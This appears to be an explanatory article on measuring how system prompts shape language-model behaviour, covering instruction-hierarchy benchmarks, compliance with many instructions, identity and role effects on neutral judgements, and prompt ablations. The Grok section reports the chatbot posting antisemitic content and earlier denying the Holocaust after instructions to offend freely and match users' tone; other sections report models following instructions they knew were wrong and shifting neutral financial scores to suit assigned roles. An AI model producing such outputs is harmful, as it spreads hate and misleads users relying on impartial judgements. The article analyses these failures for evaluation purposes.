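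Labelling the instructions and stating which one had priority raised GPT-4o's rate on the simpler prompts from 47.0% to 71.4%. Putting that statement in the user's message raised it slightly more, to 75.1%, so the gain didn't depend on the authority of the system prompt.

A model's following a system prompt doesn't prove that the prompt influenced it. When Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, all six models tended to write the longer answer. A model with that tendency will often comply with a system prompt that asks for ten sentences, but only runs without the instruction would show whether it would have written ten sentences anyway.

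Newer results look better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases on average. Compliance was lowest for rules about which tools the model may call, which could matter a great deal to a shop whose agent can issue payments.

The improvement over 2025 is hard to measure because the tests differ. Geng and colleagues mostly used conflicting demands about format, while many of McCauley and colleagues' system prompts also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. *IH-Benchmark* also includes 365 tests without a conflict, which help show whether a model failed because of the conflict or because it couldn't do the task.

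### Many instructions at once

Compliance falls as prompts get longer. Mu and colleagues added up to 20 guardrails to the prompt for an adventure game, and the pass rates of all five models approached zero. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), three models' instruction-following rates fell from about 0.96 with one instruction to between 0.20 and 0.60 with 20.

Some of that fall was unavoidable because the experimenters combined instructions at random. One prompt asked for an answer that was in JSON (a structured data format) and ended with a plain summary line, and no answer could do both.

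Measured compliance also depends on how responses are scored. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid, and counted only responses that followed every rule. With 80 rules, no model produced such a response. But a model that independently followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only $0.95^{80}$, or 1.7%, of its responses, so a score near zero is compatible with fairly good compliance with individual rules.

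Nested instructions are also difficult to follow. With three levels of nesting in *IFHierBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 satisfied the whole prompt 35.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 22.7%, while the other models did so 6% of the time or less. A refund policy with exceptions to its exceptions might be similarly hard to follow.

Even perfect compliance would not guarantee good decisions. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), five coding models received incorrect instructions for fixing a program. They mostly recognised the instructions as wrong when asked to classify them, yet they followed them and made more errors than when they worked without a diagnosis. These instructions weren't system prompts, but an outdated line in a system prompt could have the same effect.

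### The same identity in two places

Compliance scores also miss effects that nobody asked for. If the shop adds "be warm and brief", a compliance test checks the tone and length of the replies, but not whether the agent now approves more refunds.

Neumann and colleagues looked for this kind of side effect. They told six models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, union leaders or people with a chronic illness. This information appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message. The model then described each of the 50 groups in 200 words, and a classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1.

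For each described group, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across the 50 kinds of user, then averaged these gaps. The table shows how much larger the average gap was when the identity was in the system prompt:

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | +0.127 |
| Google | +0.062 | +0.197 |
| Anthropic | +0.227 | +0.335 |

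For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's own message gave the same identity.

The models also ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including loans and organ transplants. In five of the six models, the rankings differed more from those given without an identity when the system prompt named the user's group than when the user's message did. When hobbies and values only hinted at the group, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints were in the user's message than in the system prompt.

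However, the experiment changed the wording as well as the position. The user's message said "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt named the group and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that criticises centrists to a socialist may simply be following that instruction. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have needed to use the same sentences in both places.

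The study also had no neutral rewording for comparison. It treats any difference between the rankings from the two placements as a sign that position matters, but two paraphrases in the same place would probably also produce different rankings sometimes. The study is good evidence that a system prompt can skew answers by describing the user and asking the model to adapt, but weak evidence that position alone does so.

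Other studies have moved identical text, but they measured compliance instead of side effects. Mu and colleagues moved formatting instructions from the user's message to the system prompt and found that models that could follow them before the move couldn't always follow them afterward.

### Roles that change a neutral judgement

System prompts often give the model a role. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a role changes a judgement that it should not affect. Twelve models read 3,575 financial filings from large US companies. They gave each filing a neutral score for the evidence, from −1 (bad for the company) to +1 (good), and a separate score adapted to the investor. The neutral score should be the same whether the prompt assigns the role of a short seller (an investor who profits when prices fall) or a neutral analyst.

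For the four roles in the main analysis, the neutral score moved by 0.20 on average, from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. A compliance check on single answers would probably miss this, because a score of −0.2 can look like a reasonable neutral reading. The problem appears only when someone compares scores for the same filing under different roles.

The role also affected which passages the retriever selected, and this could itself have shifted the score. Asaad and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same passages for every role. On average, 69% of the shift remained, so most of the effect came from how the models interpreted the evidence.

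They then made the assistant a neutral analyst again and described a similar investor as the user. For the short seller, this removed 51% to 87% of the remaining shift, depending on the model. But the new text changed the meaning as well as the framing. It described someone who wants protection from losses, and such a person doesn't necessarily hope prices will fall.

This study has better controls than *Position is Power*, but it also lacks a neutral rewording. Using thousands of filings averages out differences between companies, but it can't show how much of the effect depends on the wording of each role. The role of a momentum trader, who follows recent price trends, partly fills this gap. It had almost no average effect, so adding a role doesn't automatically move the score. The researchers left that role out of the main figures and used the four with the strongest effects, so 0.20 overstates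 the effect of a typical role.

### Removing parts of a prompt

In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to make the agent less wordy. The line told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality.

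After users complained about the product, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the line setting word limits caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line four days after releasing it. Checking whether the agent kept to the word limits could not have revealed the drop.

Anthropic doesn't name the test, give a margin of error or report results for a neutral rewording. If the broader set contained many tests, one of them might show a 3% drop by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. It also isn't clear whether the limits themselves caused the drop or whether asking for brevity another way would have avoided it. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, since doing so had little downside and users were already complaining.

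Academic ablations usually remove larger parts of a prompt. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) tests a system that turns descriptions of business problems into mathematical ones. Removing its system prompt lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points on three benchmarks, about the same as the reported spread of the results. Removing a separate block of rules lowered it by 3.6 to 5.4 points. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), removing parts of the prompt hardly changed most scores, and the largest drop was on an ethics task. Neither paper compares these drops with the effect of a neutral rewording, which matters most for the smallest drops.

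*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) does make that comparison, for prompts that ask a model to play a participant in a psychology study. The experimenters wrote one prompt in three ways with the same information, and compared the spread of the scores with the spread across four different prompt designs:

| Model and study | Spread across three wordings (points) | Spread across four designs (points) |
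|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, study 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, study 8 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, study 2 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, study 8 | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Rewording produced 16% to 75% as much spread as changing the design. A developer who tested only the designs in the first row could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of design. The spread also tends to be slightly larger across four versions than across three, so the designs may matter slightly less than the table suggests.

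### Grok in July 2025

The best-known ablation of a deployed system prompt came after Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler in July 2025. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies to posts on the social network X.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. This line was the first suspected cause of the offensive posts that followed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused them.

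xAI gave its own explanation a few days later in a series of posts on Grok's account. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, judged them to be an official company statement and not something the chatbot had generated. According to the statement, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

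xAI said it had then run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the passage, which names three instructions:

- Tell it like it is, and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Match the tone, context and language of the post.
- Reply "just like a human", be engaging and don't repeat what the post already says.

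If xAI's account is right, the old instructions were a cause of the offensive replies, since the replies depended on text that the company could remove. The account also shows that a harmful instruction can look ordinary. Many companies would happily tell a chatbot to match a customer's tone, which produces suitable replies to most posts but invites hateful replies to hateful ones.

The ablation doesn't rule out the model itself as another cause. A different model might have refused to write such replies even with the same three lines in its prompt, and Czopek reports that Grok's training probably contributed.

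In its statement, xAI gives no figures that would let outsiders check the finding. It doesn't say which posts it used as tests, how often Grok's replies were offensive with and without each line, or whether it tried neutral rewordings. It also doesn't say whether one line was enough to cause the harm or all three were needed. If all three were needed, removing any one would have stopped the harm, so each would have looked fully responsible.

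It is also unclear what xAI tested before the update. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked whether earlier evaluations had given any warning. The letter also cited an incident in May, when Grok denied the Holocaust. xAI had blamed that incident on an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review.

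### Why prompts are hard to ablate

**Lines in a system prompt can interact.** Anthropic says its length limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. A prompt with 20 lines has 190 pairs, so instead of testing every pair, a developer might remove random groups of lines, as some attribution methods do with sentences.

Companies also tend to change many things at once. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied an agent that helps people reflect on their careers. The trial team had rewritten the agent's whole prompt between two studies with different participants, so nobody could tell whether a change in its behaviour came from the new prompt or the new participants.

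**Wording and meaning change together.** As with a document, deleting a line also shortens the prompt. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) separates such effects for messages from users, by comparing a biased message with both a neutral message and no message:

$$|m_b| - |m_\varnothing| = \big(|m_n| - |m_\varnothing|\big) + \big(|m_b| - |m_n|\big)$$

Here $m_b$, $m_n$ and $m_\varnothing$ are the model's measured bias with the biased message, the neutral message and no message. The first bracket is the effect of adding any message, and the last is the effect of the message's content.

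The same calculation works for a line in a system prompt. Suppose the refund agent approves 4% of forbidden refunds without the line "be generous to loyal customers" and 12% with it. If a neutral line of the same length gives 7%, then 3 of the 8 added percentage points come from adding a line at all, and 5 come from its content.

Testing one neutral replacement for an instruction isn't enough, because a sentence such as "this is only background" might also weaken the instructions around it. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) weakens an instruction inside a document in four ways: deleting it, making it an optional suggestion, or replacing it with either of two sentences that say they require nothing. A developer could do the same with a system prompt.

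**The effect may depend on the model.** According to Willison's notes, Anthropic has since cut the Claude Code system prompt by 80%, and lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. A line that helped an older model may therefore worsen a newer one's work.

**The effect may appear only on rare requests.** If a line in the system prompt causes one terrible reply in every 10,000 requests, a test with 1,000 typical requests has only about a 10% chance of including one. A developer would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance. A service that handles a million requests a day would produce about 100 such replies daily.

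Searching for the requests that cause trouble is more efficient. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this for unintended behaviours in Claude models, with and without Anthropic's published system prompts. Including the prompts greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them, so tests without them would have overstated the problem. The experimenters couldn't tell whether the detailed instructions were responsible or whether other text would have helped too. A neutral prompt of equal length would have been a useful comparison.

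The wording of a line often suggests which requests to try. If the refund shop tells its agent to match the customer's tone, it should test the agent on abusive messages, even if very few customers send them.
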